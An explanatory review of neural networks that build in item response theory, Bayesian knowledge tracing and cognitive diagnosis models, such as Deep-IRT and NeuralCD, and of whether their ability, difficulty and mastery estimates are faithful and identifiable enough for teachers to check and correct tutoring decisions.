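# Neural networks with cognitive and psychometric models built in, and whether they let people oversee AI decisions

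## What it means to build a cognitive model into a neural network

A neural network learns its calculations from data, and the numbers passed between its layers usually don't correspond to anything a person could name. In a hybrid model, a cognitive, psychometric or clinical model fixes part of the network's calculation. (Psychometrics is the science of measuring abilities and other traits with tests.) Some of the numbers inside a hybrid therefore represent things people can name, such as a student's mastery of a skill, the difficulty of a test question, or an irregular border on a skin lesion. Many hybrids are designed for education and medicine, where a teacher or clinician is responsible for the decision. The hope is that this person, the overseer, can check and correct a quantity they already understand.

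Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a course from the American company Carnegie Learning, shows why this might matter. Its software keeps a student in a section until it estimates that she has mastered every skill there, or until the problems run out. Teachers can overrule it and move her on. In *Mastery Learning in Practice*, Israni, Pane and Sales (2018) examined the software's logs for 4,460 students at 18 high schools in a large randomised trial of the course. Moving students on before mastery probably lowered their scores on the final test, though the effect varied widely between classrooms. The trial did not randomise these overrides, so this evidence is weaker than the trial's own results. The course worked better in the trial's second year, when students left sections unmastered more often. A teacher may well be right to overrule the software, but to judge that, the teacher needs to know why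 it is keeping the student in the section.

Suppose the student is stuck on linear equations with variables on both sides. One system gives her a 62% chance of solving the next problem. Another estimates her mastery at 0.97 for combining like terms and 0.58 for moving a variable across the equals sign, where the course requires 0.95 for each. The 62% could reflect a weak skill, a careless week or a hard problem, so the teacher can do little with it. The skill estimates identify a specific weakness that the teacher can test with two problems on the board, and dispute if the student solves them. *DIKT* (2026) proposes a tutoring model with skill-level diagnosis because a forecast of the next answer doesn't show the different paths of mastery that students can follow. Whether the teacher should trust the 0.58 depends on how the system calculated it.

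### The models that hybrids borrow from

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that give the chance of a correct answer from a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Testing organisations use it to score exams such as the GRE. In its simplest form, with one parameter per question, the formula is

P(correct) = sigmoid(ability − difficulty), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises that chance to about 73%, and one less lowers it to about 27%. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, so a teacher can compare them directly. Fuller versions add a slope for each question and a minimum chance of success to account for lucky guesses. The basic theory treats ability as constant, which is reasonable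 for an afternoon's exam. *A Survey of Explainable Knowledge Tracing* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) notes that this assumption is poorly suited to months of learning.

Knowledge tracing is the task of predicting a student's next answer from past answers, usually by estimating what the student knows as that knowledge changes. For each skill an exercise requires, performance factors analysis adds a baseline, the number of past successes times one weight, and the number of past failures times another. It sums these terms across skills and passes the total through the same sigmoid.

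Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), which Corbett and Anderson (1994) introduced in *Knowledge tracing*, assumes instead that a student either has or has not mastered a skill. Four parameters describe each skill. P(L) is the probability that the student has already mastered it, and T is the chance of learning it at each step. G is the chance of guessing right without mastery, and S is the chance of slipping, which means answering wrongly despite mastery. Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, give the standard equations. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule revises the probability of mastery to

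P(L | correct) = P(L)(1 − S) / [P(L)(1 − S) + (1 − P(L))G],

and after a wrong answer to

P(L | wrong) = P(L)S / [P(L)S + (1 − P(L))(1 − G)].

The model then allows for learning from the exercise itself. If the student does not forget, as the original version assumes, the new estimate is

P(L next) = P(L | answer) + (1 − P(L | answer))T.

Suppose a student has a 0.40 prior probability of having mastered a skill, with a slip rate of 0.10, a guess rate of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.15, and she answers a question correctly. The probability that she has mastered the skill and doesn't slip is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the probability that she hasn't mastered it but guesses correctly is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The revised estimate of mastery is therefore 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. The learning step adds 0.25 × 0.15, which raises the estimate to about 0.79. A wrong answer would have lowered it to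 about 0.22.

A tutor uses a cut-off to turn this estimate into a decision. *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.95 as the widely adopted cut-off. After a second correct answer, Bayes' rule raises the same student's estimate to 0.943, and the learning step then raises it to 0.952. She moves on because the model includes the assumption that students learn from practice, and a teacher who doubts this can find the exact line of the calculation where it enters. The paper reports that BKT predicts answers less well than newer methods, but that real tutoring systems still use it widely because teachers can use its estimates of mastery.

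Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) gives up those readable steps. In 2015 Piech, Bassen and colleagues, in *Deep Knowledge Tracing*, trained a recurrent neural network, a kind that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. At each step the network takes in which exercise the student attempted and whether she succeeded. It combines this with its previous hidden state h, a list of 200 numbers, and computes a chance of success y for every exercise. In the simpler of the two versions they tried, the equations are

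h(t) = tanh(A·x(t) + B·h(t−1) + c) and y(t) = sigmoid(D·h(t) + d),

where x(t) encodes the latest answer and training sets the matrices A, B and D and the offsets c and d. Training rewards the network only for predicting the next answer. No equation reserves a place for mastery, guessing or slipping, and no expert has to label which skill each exercise needs.

DKT was appealing because it predicted students' answers better than BKT in early tests. Piech and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. On data from ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor, DKT reached 0.86 against 0.69 for the best earlier version of BKT. On data from Khan Academy, it reached 0.85 against 0.68 for standard BKT. Pradhan and colleagues note that later comparisons narrowed the gap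 on several datasets by adding forgetting to BKT.

Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen (2025), in *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?*, call a knowledge-tracing model interpretable if it explicitly estimates each student's ability on each skill at each step. Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) offers no immediate way to extract such an estimate from its hidden state. A teacher could average DKT's predictions over all the exercises that involve a skill, but that average would mix the student's knowledge with the difficulty of the exercises. Item response theory (IRT) separates the two by design.

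### Where structure can enter a network

Hybrid designs try to keep the network's predictive power and recover the named quantities. They differ mostly in where the designer puts the structure.

A designer can fix only the last step of the network, as in Deep-IRT. The network can compute an ability and a difficulty in any way, and the IRT formula turns them into a prediction. A designer can also place the named quantities in a middle layer. A concept bottleneck model first predicts findings a clinician would recognise, such as an irregular border, and then computes the diagnosis from them. A third option is to constrain the network's weights. Experts often draw up a Q-matrix, a table of which skills each exercise requires, and the designer can use it to remove every connection between an exercise and the skills it does not need. Forbidding negative weights along a path guarantees that more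 mastery never lowers the predicted chance of success.

A built-in cognitive model can also control how estimates of a student change over time. In BKTransformer, which Badrinath and Pardos introduced in 2025 and Pradhan and colleagues describe, a neural network supplies the parameters for Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), and BKT's equations update the estimate of the student's mastery. An overseer can still see the guessing, slipping and learning rates, but not why the network produced those values.

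A training penalty gives a looser hold. The designer adds a cost for breaking a rule to the ordinary prediction error, so that training minimises

error + λ × (size of the violation).

A large λ makes the network follow the rule more closely, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. But training only encourages the network to follow the rule, so the finished network can still break it for a student unlike those in the training data, whereas removing a connection constrains the network for every student. Language models have made another approach possible, in which a model writes a plain-language summary of what a student knows and a later step makes its prediction from that text.

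*Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) surveys many related designs, including networks constrained by physical equations and networks in which each neuron represents a logical statement. It also covers cognitive architectures, which are general computational models of the mind such as ACT-R, the theory behind the Cognitive Tutor.

Most of these designs fix the form of a calculation and leave its inputs to training. An IRT output layer, for example, guarantees that the network subtracts one number from another, but not that the first number is ability. Bai and colleagues say the aim of adding such modules is to make a deep network resemble an interpretable model from the outside. An overseer has most reason to test that outside resemblance.

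### Built-in structure and explanations computed afterwards

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a program trained on human-written examples to justify decisions may produce convincing explanations that have no connection to the calculation they describe. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual basis for the prediction.

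Most explanations of neural networks come from a second method that a developer applies after training an opaque model. This method may highlight the influential parts of an image or fit a simple formula that imitates the model's outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that where decisions deeply affect people's lives, developers should build models that people can understand directly. She reasons that an explanation that matched the original model completely could replace it, and that any other explanation must misdescribe the model somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the overseer cannot tell which ones.

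Agreement on outputs would not be enough anyway, because two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so ProPublica's model could use race even if COMPAS never did. Her reply challenges ProPublica's evidence but doesn't settle whether the scores are fair. Rudin adds that overseers often know something the database lacks, which is a practical problem for teachers and doctors too. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who cannot see how the score is calculated may count that factor wrongly or assume that the score already includes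 it.

Rudin calls it a myth that models must lose accuracy to be readable, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. She reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. For images, she concedes that deep learning brought major gains and that interpretability is much harder to define, but she holds that designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. Her case is therefore strongest for data such as questionnaire answers and weaker for hybrid models that read X-rays.

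Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherent interpretability" is only a claim until someone has tested it, a standard that would apply to every hybrid. They argue that built-in explanations should be tested in the same way as those computed afterwards. Their cautionary example is attention, a mechanism by which a network weights parts of its input. Researchers treated these weights as a ready-made explanation until experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, so they propose asking how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

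### Three questions to ask of a hybrid

One test of a built-in cognitive model is whether the decision depends only on the quantities the model names. Plain Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) passes, because with a mastery cut-off of 0.95, two students with the same estimated mastery get the same treatment, whatever else the logs contain. A hybrid can fail if the network has a second path to the output that bypasses the named layer, or if training makes a value labelled "mastery" carry other information too. In either case, a teacher who corrects the mastery value corrects only part of what drove the decision.

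Those quantities may not measure what they are named for. Even BKT has this problem, because its parameters can lack identifiability, the property that the data determine a parameter's value uniquely. For example, two classes could share the slip and learning rates from the worked example but differ in initial mastery and guessing. In one, 40% of students begin with mastery and the guess rate is 0.20. In the other, 16% begin with mastery and the guess rate is 0.40. Both classes should get 48% of first problems and 54% of second problems right, and their averages match at every later step too. Each student's sequence of right and wrong answers contains more information than the averages, but Pradhan and colleagues still describe it as a well-known problem that several sets of BKT parameters may explain the same data equally well. Modellers often choose between such sets by assumption. Zhang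 and colleagues capped guessing and slipping at 0.3, which would rule out the second class's parameters whatever the data showed.

The same study allows a rough check on what a mastery estimate measures, using logs from Rori, a mathematics tutor that children in seven African countries reach through WhatsApp. Students who finished a lesson with an estimate of 0.98 or more got 83% of the next lesson's questions right, against 53% for those who finished below 0.3. The gap shrank from 30 points to about 7 once the analysis accounted for general differences between students and between problems. The estimate seems to carry some information about readiness for the next lesson, but much of the raw gap probably reflects differences between the students themselves. Scruggs and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Khalid and colleagues, found that a very simple baseline predicted final test scores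 in a game-based course better than the ability estimates of most knowledge-tracing models did.

Only a comparison of people's actual decisions can show whether overseers decide better when they see the named quantities. A teacher may ignore a sound estimate, or make a worse decision by trusting a poor one because it has a familiar name. Khalid and colleagues ran such a comparison with teachers. However, better decisions don't show that a system's explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon do better at their task because the type of highlight would tell them whether the answer was correct, even though every explanation would be false.

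## Using a test-theory formula as the output layer

One of the simplest ways to build a hybrid is to change only the last step of a knowledge-tracing network. *Deep-IRT* (Yeung, 2019) makes an existing network produce a student's ability and a question's difficulty, which the one-parameter formula from item response theory (IRT) turns into the chance of a correct answer. The main weakness is that the network can predict well even when its "ability" value partly describes the question. Later designs fix this to different degrees.

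### How Deep-IRT reaches a prediction

Yeung started from the dynamic key-value memory network (DKVMN), which stores information in two tables. The first has one row for each hidden concept and is the same for every student. The network learns these concepts during training, and nobody labels them. The second table has a matching row of numbers for each concept. These rows describe one student's current state and change after every answer.

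Suppose the student is about to attempt a question on ordering fractions. The network represents the question as a list of numbers, k, and compares k with each row of the first table. It converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, a step called attention. If the weights on three concepts are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the network adds 70% of the student's row for the first concept, 20% of the second and 10% of the third. The result, r, summarises the student's state on the concepts that matter for this question. The network then joins r and k end to end and passes them through another layer to get a list of features, f.

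In the original network, a final layer turns f straight into a probability. Deep-IRT replaces that layer with two small networks and a formula:

ability = tanh(A·f + a)

difficulty = tanh(B·k + b)

P(correct) = sigmoid(3 × ability − difficulty)

Training sets the weights A and B and the offsets a and b, and the tanh function keeps ability and difficulty between −1 and 1. Without the factor of 3, the prediction could never exceed sigmoid(2), or about 88%. The factor raises that ceiling to about 98%, but it also puts ability and difficulty on different scales. An ability of 0.4 and a difficulty of 0.4 give sigmoid(0.8), or 69%, where ordinary IRT would give 50%. A teacher's dashboard would have to rescale the two numbers to make them directly comparable.

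After the student answers, the network updates the second table. It uses the question and the answer to calculate how much of each row to erase and what to add, then scales both changes by the attention weights, so a fractions question mostly changes the rows that the network connects with fractions. The whole system is trained only to predict answers, and the training data contain no ability or difficulty values for it to match.

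Yeung tested Deep-IRT on four public datasets and one from Find Solution Ai, the Hong Kong company where Yeung worked. The table gives the AUC, averaged over five runs, for Deep-IRT, the original memory network and deep knowledge tracing (DKT).

| Dataset | Deep-IRT | Original memory network | DKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.8165 | 0.8161 | 0.8156 |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.7288 | 0.7294 | 0.7285 |
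| College engineering course | 0.8309 | 0.8317 | 0.8271 |
| Simulated students | 0.8298 | 0.8297 | 0.8165 |
| Hong Kong maths app | 0.6869 | 0.6840 | 0.6942 |

None of the AUC differences between Deep-IRT and the original network was statistically significant, though Yeung rightly adds that this doesn't prove the two are equal. In *Improving Interpretability of Deep Sequential Knowledge Tracing Models with Question-centric Cognitive Representations*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on three datasets and also found almost no gap. On ASSISTments 2009, the AUC was 0.7465 with the formula and 0.7473 without it. Both scores are well below Yeung's, probably because the data were prepared differently, which is one reason not to compare scores across papers. Newer networks were more accurate than both models by then, but the 2023 results still support the finding that the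 formula itself reduces accuracy very little.

### Whether the numbers mean ability and difficulty

The last step of Deep-IRT is faithful by construction because the prediction depends only on the ability and the difficulty. Anyone who has these two numbers can recompute the prediction on a calculator. This guarantee doesn't cover the layers that produce the two numbers.

Yeung checked Deep-IRT's difficulty estimates using data on 131 questions from five topics in the Hong Kong app, whose publisher had rated every question as easy, medium or hard. The estimates correlated 0.56 with the share of students who got a question wrong at their first attempt, but only 0.08 with the publisher's ratings. With so few questions, a correlation of 0.08 is hard to distinguish from no relationship.

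The share of wrong answers correlated 0.40 with the publisher's ratings, and the difficulty from an ordinary IRT model correlated 0.39 with them. Those two simple measures correlated 0.96 with each other, which makes Deep-IRT the outlier. The publisher's ratings may be poor, and Yeung leaves open the possibility that Deep-IRT's difficulties are more accurate, but a plausible explanation is that some of each question's difficulty had ended up in another part of the model.

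The ability estimates also moved in unexpected directions. Yeung picked one ASSISTments student at random and plotted the first 50 answers. The student's estimated ability to solve equations with more than two steps went up after the student got one wrong, and went down when the student solved simpler equations correctly. This example covers only one student, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

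A rise after a wrong answer can be reasonable, because students can learn from their mistakes. With the slip, guess and learning rates from the earlier worked example, Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) raises a student's estimated chance of having mastered the skill from 5% to about 16% after a wrong answer. The whole rise comes from BKT's visible learning step. Deep-IRT has no separate term for learning, so the teacher cannot tell whether a rise represents learning, noise or an adjustment for the question.

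Deep-IRT can adjust its ability estimate for the question because it computes ability from f, which contains k, the question itself. The ability network can therefore make allowances for a hard question, when only the difficulty value should reflect that. For example, if Deep-IRT reports an ability of 0.4 and a difficulty of 0.2, the formula gives sigmoid(3 × 0.4 − 0.2) = sigmoid(1.0), or 0.73. An ability of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0.5 give sigmoid(1.5 − 0.5), which is also 0.73. Because both pairs give the student's answer the same probability, the answer can't show which pair is right, and the prediction error doesn't favor either one in training. But a teacher would read the second pair as describing a stronger student and a harder question.

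This also undermines corrections. Say the system reports the second pair, and a teacher who knows the question well lowers its difficulty from 0.5 to 0.2. The formula now gives sigmoid(1.3), or 79%. The original 73% may have been right, because the ability of 0.5 could already have included an allowance for the overstated difficulty. If so, the teacher's accurate correction to the difficulty made the forecast worse.

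The same swap is possible for every question. If the network adds some amount to a question's difficulty and a third of that amount to each student's ability on that question, the predictions don't change, as long as both values stay between −1 and 1. The amount can differ between questions, so even their order from easiest to hardest is uncertain. The small networks in Deep-IRT can't make every such swap exactly, but the training objective doesn't discourage it.

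Ordinary IRT has a much milder version of this problem. Each student has one ability for the whole test, so raising the difficulty of a single question would worsen the predictions for that question. Only shifting all abilities and difficulties by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged, and test designers can rule that out with a convention, such as setting the average ability to zero. Rates of learning and forgetting may have a similar problem. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) notes that modellers typically inspect forgetting rates informally without testing whether they could be recovered from the data.

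### Keeping the question out of the ability estimate

Tsutsumi objects that the original model can give the same student different abilities at the same moment, depending on the question. The obvious fix is to compute ability without the question's features. Tsutsumi, Kinoshita and Ueno (2021), in *Deep-IRT with independent student and item networks*, proposed separate networks for the student and the question, and Tsutsumi (2023), in *Item response theory based on deep learning*, developed and tested the design.

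In the new design, the student network receives the student's state and the attention weights, which depend on the skill the question tests. A separate item network produces one difficulty for the question and another for its skill, and the formula subtracts their sum from three times the ability. Splitting the difficulty addresses a second flaw. On the ASSISTments data, Yeung had given Deep-IRT only the skill each question tests, so every question on a skill had the same difficulty.

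Testing whether the repair works requires simulated students, because real students' true ability is unknown. Yeung had data on simulated students with known abilities and question difficulties, but used it only to compare predictive accuracy. Tsutsumi simulated 2,000 students whose ability drifted over time, used 1,800 to fit the question parameters, and compared the estimated abilities of the other 200 with the true values. With 50 questions and the slowest drift, Deep-IRT's estimates correlated 0.63 with true ability and the separate networks' estimates correlated 0.89. The separate networks did better in all 16 combinations of drift speed and number of questions, but their advantage shrank to between 0.02 and 0.06 when ability changed fastest.

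On real answers from ASSISTments 2009, both models had an AUC of 0.8134 when Tsutsumi gave them only the skill tags. A school system choosing by AUC would have seen no difference between them, even though one had recovered ability much better in the simulations. Accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a hybrid's named quantities measure what they are named for.

The simulated students were easier to measure than real ones, because an IRT formula with a single ability generated their answers. The repair is also incomplete because the attention weights still depend on the skill. The model can still lower every student's estimated ability in fractions when it should raise the estimated difficulty of fractions. This makes comparisons of one student's strengths across skills less reliable, but doesn't affect comparisons between students on the same skill.

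Some ability estimates also still move in odd ways. *DeepIRT with a Hypernetwork to Optimize the Degree of Forgetting*, by Tsutsumi, Guo and Ueno, added a component that weighs a student's history against the latest answer before updating the student's state. It raised AUC from 0.7415 to 0.7685 on ASSISTments 2017, where students answered 551 questions on average. But in an example from Tsutsumi, a later version of this model raised its estimate of a student's ability at percentages while the student got two questions wrong. Tsutsumi explains that the estimate also reflects earlier answers and so responds late to a change. That delay is reasonable for a forecast, but a teacher who sees the estimate rise after two mistakes may well stop trusting it.

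### Changing what goes into the formula

Chen and colleagues set out to fix the assumption that all questions on a skill are interchangeable. Their model, QIKT, tracks the individual questions a student has answered as well as the skills, and calculates

P(correct) = sigmoid(acquisition + mastery + application).

The acquisition score summarises what the student has gained from particular questions, and the mastery score summarises the student's state using skills alone. The application score combines that state with the next question to estimate how well the student can apply their knowledge to it. Chen and colleagues describe the layer that turns these scores into a prediction as based on IRT, but it has no difficulty term. If the three scores are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.8, the prediction is 50%, and a teacher can't tell whether the −0.8 reflects a hard question or a student who struggles to apply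 what they know.

QIKT does restrict how freely the network can move value between the scores. Chen and colleagues added terms to the training error that push individual scores to predict the answer on their own as well as in the sum. This turns those scores into forecasts of the same event, whereas a teacher would want them to measure different things. The effect on accuracy was again small or favourable. The layer lowered AUC from 0.7887 to 0.7878 on ASSISTments 2009 and raised it from 0.8327 to 0.8408 on a set of algebra data. The evidence for what the scores mean is much more limited, and consists mainly of plots of individual students' estimates over time.

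Many exercises need several skills at once, which a single ability score represents badly. *XKT* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses multidimensional IRT, which estimates several abilities for each student.

Another option is to take the ability from an ordinary IRT model and teach the network to reproduce it. Girard, Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *RegKT*, first fit IRT to the training students, which gives each student one ability. They then train a DKT network with two outputs. One is the usual list of predictions and the other is an ability estimate, which the network computes from the same hidden state. The training objective is

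prediction error + ε × (gap between the final ability estimate and the IRT ability),

and setting ε to zero gives back plain DKT.

This repairs the weakness in Deep-IRT's ability estimate, because the target comes from a model in which a student's ability can't vary with the question. But RegKT gives up the faithful last step, because its predictions come from the hidden state without passing through the ability estimate. A teacher who corrected the estimate would therefore not change the predictions, and two students with the same reported ability could receive different predictions on every exercise. Girard and colleagues argue that deriving the estimate from the model's internal state makes it more faithful than an explanation computed afterwards. The estimate and the predictions do share a hidden state, but how closely they agree for a given student has to be measured.

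The training target is also limited because IRT treats ability as fixed. A student who began badly and finished well gets one value for the whole period, and training pulls the network's final estimate towards it. Girard and colleagues plot one new student's estimate converging on a "ground truth" ability, but they concede in a footnote that this is only another IRT estimate, fitted to the full dataset, so the plot shows that the network can reproduce IRT estimates.

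The penalty did improve prediction. RegKT had a higher AUC than DKT on all five datasets, including 0.772 against 0.741 on the 500 most-answered questions in ASSISTments 2009. Girard and colleagues attribute this to the simple model, which they say discourages the network from overfitting to noise in small datasets. Their results are preliminary, and they mostly used very small networks so they could plot the hidden states.

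### Ability and difficulty in tutoring conversations

In a conversation with a tutor there is no fixed bank of questions, and a hint can make the next step much easier. Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, treat each request from the tutor as a new test question and use a language model to estimate both quantities. They give the model the original problem and the conversation so far and ask for a one-word judgement of the student, GOOD or BAD. Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a score to every candidate, and the ability is the score for GOOD minus the score for BAD. A second prompt adds the tutor's new request, and the difficulty is the score for HARD minus the score for EASY. The prediction is

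P(correct) = sigmoid(s × (ability − difficulty)),

where training sets a single sensitivity, s, for all students and tasks. Training also adjusts the language model itself so that these predictions match whether students answered correctly.

Here the ability estimate doesn't depend on the tutor's next request, so it can't pick up the task's difficulty in the way Deep-IRT's could. But the difficulty estimate can now reflect the student's ability. The difficulty prompt includes the conversation, with all the student's mistakes, so the model can rate a task as harder because this student is struggling. A tutor might find that useful, but the difficulty estimate would then be a judgement about the student.

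Huang and colleagues tested the design on real conversations from Eedi, a mathematics platform, and on conversations between human tutors and simulated students. Compared with an earlier language-model method that did not model difficulty separately, AUC rose from 0.6489 to 0.6525 on the real conversations and from 0.7599 to 0.7659 on the simulated ones. On the real conversations, the average predicted difficulty of a skill correlated 0.37 with the share of wrong answers on that skill. This is better than chance but accounts for only about 14% of the variation between skills. It is also weak evidence about the difficulty of single requests, and the tutor has to pitch each request at the right level. A language model marked the answers right or wrong, so its errors affect both sides of the comparison.

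Here too, estimated ability can rise while a student is getting questions wrong. In one Eedi conversation, a tutor helps a student interpret a diagram in which the number 15 spans three of four boxes. The student gets four of the tutor's five questions wrong, yet estimated ability rises from 0.224 to 0.628. Yeung had called a rise after a wrong answer counterintuitive, but Huang and colleagues present this one as a strength because, they argue, the tutor's hints help the student learn despite the errors.

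They may be right, but the student's last answer was still wrong, and the tutor then had to point out the three boxes. Huang and colleagues also show that average ability rises steadily with practice on the three most common skills, as theories of gradual learning would predict, but a simple count of how often the skill had come up would also rise steadily. A more direct check would be to give students a similar problem without hints after the conversation and see whether those with higher final estimates solve it more often.

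## Tying network inputs to skills and forcing mastery to help

Deep-IRT's formula fixes how ability and difficulty combine, but the network learns what goes into each. Neural cognitive diagnosis (NeuralCD) also constrains the inputs, by using an expert's Q-matrix and prohibiting negative weights. These constraints determine which skill a number belongs to and which end of its scale is better, but not what a mastery of 0.6 means or whether a student's answers contain any evidence for it.

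### How NeuralCD reaches a prediction

Cognitive diagnosis is the task of estimating a student's mastery of each skill from a set of answers. Unlike knowledge tracing, it treats mastery as constant while the student answers, as Wang, Gao and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Models for Cognitive Diagnosis* (2024). NeuralCD is the work of Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cognitive Diagnosis for Intelligent Education Systems*. Their network stores one number between 0 and 1 for every student and skill. Each exercise has a difficulty for each skill and a single discrimination, which describes how sharply the exercise separates strong students from weak ones. For each skill, the network calculates

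input = Q × (mastery − difficulty) × discrimination,

where Q is 1 if the Q-matrix lists the skill for that exercise and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a student has mastery of 0.9 in fractions and 0.2 in percentages, and attempts an exercise that needs only fractions. The exercise has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 0.8. The input for fractions is (0.9 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.32, and the input for percentages is 0, so the network receives (0.32, 0). If a teacher raises the student's mastery of percentages to 0.7, the inputs and the prediction stay the same. If the teacher raises the mastery of fractions to 1.0, the first input becomes 0.40.

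The inputs then pass through layers of 512 and 256 units to a single output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and an offset, and applies the sigmoid, which always rises with its input. Because every weight is positive, a larger input raises the outputs of all 512 units, then those of the next layer, and then the prediction. The slope of the prediction with respect to mastery is the discrimination times a sum of products, one for each path through the network, and every factor in those products is positive. A negative weight could make some paths lower the prediction as mastery rises.

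Training adjusts the mastery values, the exercise values and the weights together to predict right and wrong answers. When a student answers correctly and the prediction was too low, training tends to raise the student's mastery values for the skills the exercise requires and doesn't change the others.

Without the constraints, the skill names might not match what the numbers measure. A network with free weights could store fractions mastery upside down, with 0.1 for the strongest students and 0.9 for the weakest, and correct for it with a negative weight. It could also swap the columns for two skills. *On the Identifiability of Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) proves a related point about older diagnostic models, where the data can identify groups of students but not which label belongs to each. *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models* (2026) relies on a similar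 constraint, assuming that mastering a skill strictly raises the chance of success on exercises that test only that skill.

NeuralCD's prediction also depends on the student only through the mastery values, so when a teacher corrects the value for a required skill, the prediction always moves in the expected direction. But the teacher can't work out the size of the change on a calculator, as they could with Deep-IRT, because hundreds of units lie between the mastery values and the prediction.

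### Accuracy and agreement with students' answers

Wang and colleagues tested NeuralCD on 864,722 answers from 10,268 students, mostly from Chinese high-school mathematics exams, and on 324,572 answers from 4,163 students on ASSISTments. On the exam data, its AUC was 0.820, against 0.813 for multidimensional item response theory (IRT), and the two models predicted the same share of answers correctly. On ASSISTments, its AUC was 0.749, against 0.732 for the best older method, which came from recommender systems, and 0.685 for one-ability IRT. Later networks have outperformed NeuralCD. *Endowing Interpretability for Neural Cognitive Diagnosis by Efficient Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Yang, Qin and Yu, 2024) reports that a model that adds a map of relations between skills scored 0.833 on data from the Taiwanese platform Junyi, against 0.807 for NeuralCD.

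The ASSISTments result assumes that a student's mastery of a skill is constant, even though students there practise each skill until they meet a target such as three right answers in a row. Wang and colleagues argue that mastery is stable enough for this assumption, since each student's scores on a skill vary about as much as in the exam data. But that measure ignores the order of the answers. A student who gets four wrong and then four right has the same variation as one who alternates, though only the first pattern looks like learning.

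To check the mastery values, Wang and colleagues used a measure called degree of agreement. For pairs of students with different estimated mastery of a skill, it measures how often the student with the higher estimate did better on exercises that both attempted. NeuralCD scored well above DINA, an older model that assumes a student who lacks any required skill can answer correctly only by guessing. DINA scored only slightly above random mastery values. Agreement fell sharply when Wang and colleagues removed the positive-weight rule or made the network learn its own Q-matrix. *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (2025) reports a similar result for personality traits, where agreement without the monotonicity rule was close to the random baseline.

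These results support the claim that the constraints matter, but agreement is a fairly weak test of whether each skill's score measures that skill. If the network copied one general mathematics ability into every skill, strong students would still rank above weak ones on each skill, and agreement could be high. Using a similar measure, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability and Explainability for Personalized Learner Modeling*, also found that NeuralCD and other models of its type agreed better with the answers used in training than with answers held back from it. They call this gap explainability overfitting.

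### What the mastery number leaves open

Wang and colleagues present monotonicity as the property that ensures interpretability. It fixes the direction of mastery's effect, but a teacher also needs to know the scale to interpret a mastery value. In one of their examples, a student with a mastery of 0.60 in ordering fractions correctly answers an exercise whose difficulty for that skill is 0.35. As in ordinary IRT, adding the same amount to every mastery and difficulty value for the skill leaves the predictions unchanged. Values of 0.70 and 0.45 would therefore fit equally well, provided all the values stayed between 0 and 1.

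The network can also stretch or shrink the scale. If it halves the distance of every mastery and difficulty value from 0.5 and doubles the first-layer weights, every prediction again stays the same. The student with 0.9 in fractions and 0.2 in percentages now has 0.7 and 0.35. A fixed cut-off, such as the 0.95 that tutors use with Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), would therefore be arbitrary. Comparing a student's mastery of fractions with their mastery of percentages is also risky, because the network can shift each skill separately. Neither change affects how students rank on the same skill, so NeuralCD is better suited to forming a group for extra fractions practice than to declaring that someone has mastered fractions.

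A more serious problem arises when a student has never practised a skill. Q is 0 for that skill in every exercise the student has attempted, so training never changes the student's value for it from its random starting point. If the starting values are set as Wang and colleagues describe, nearly all the mastery values for ASSISTments would begin between 0.48 and 0.52. A report would then show a mastery of about 0.5 for the skill "percentages" for a student who has never seen a percentages exercise, and a teacher could easily read that as half-learned.

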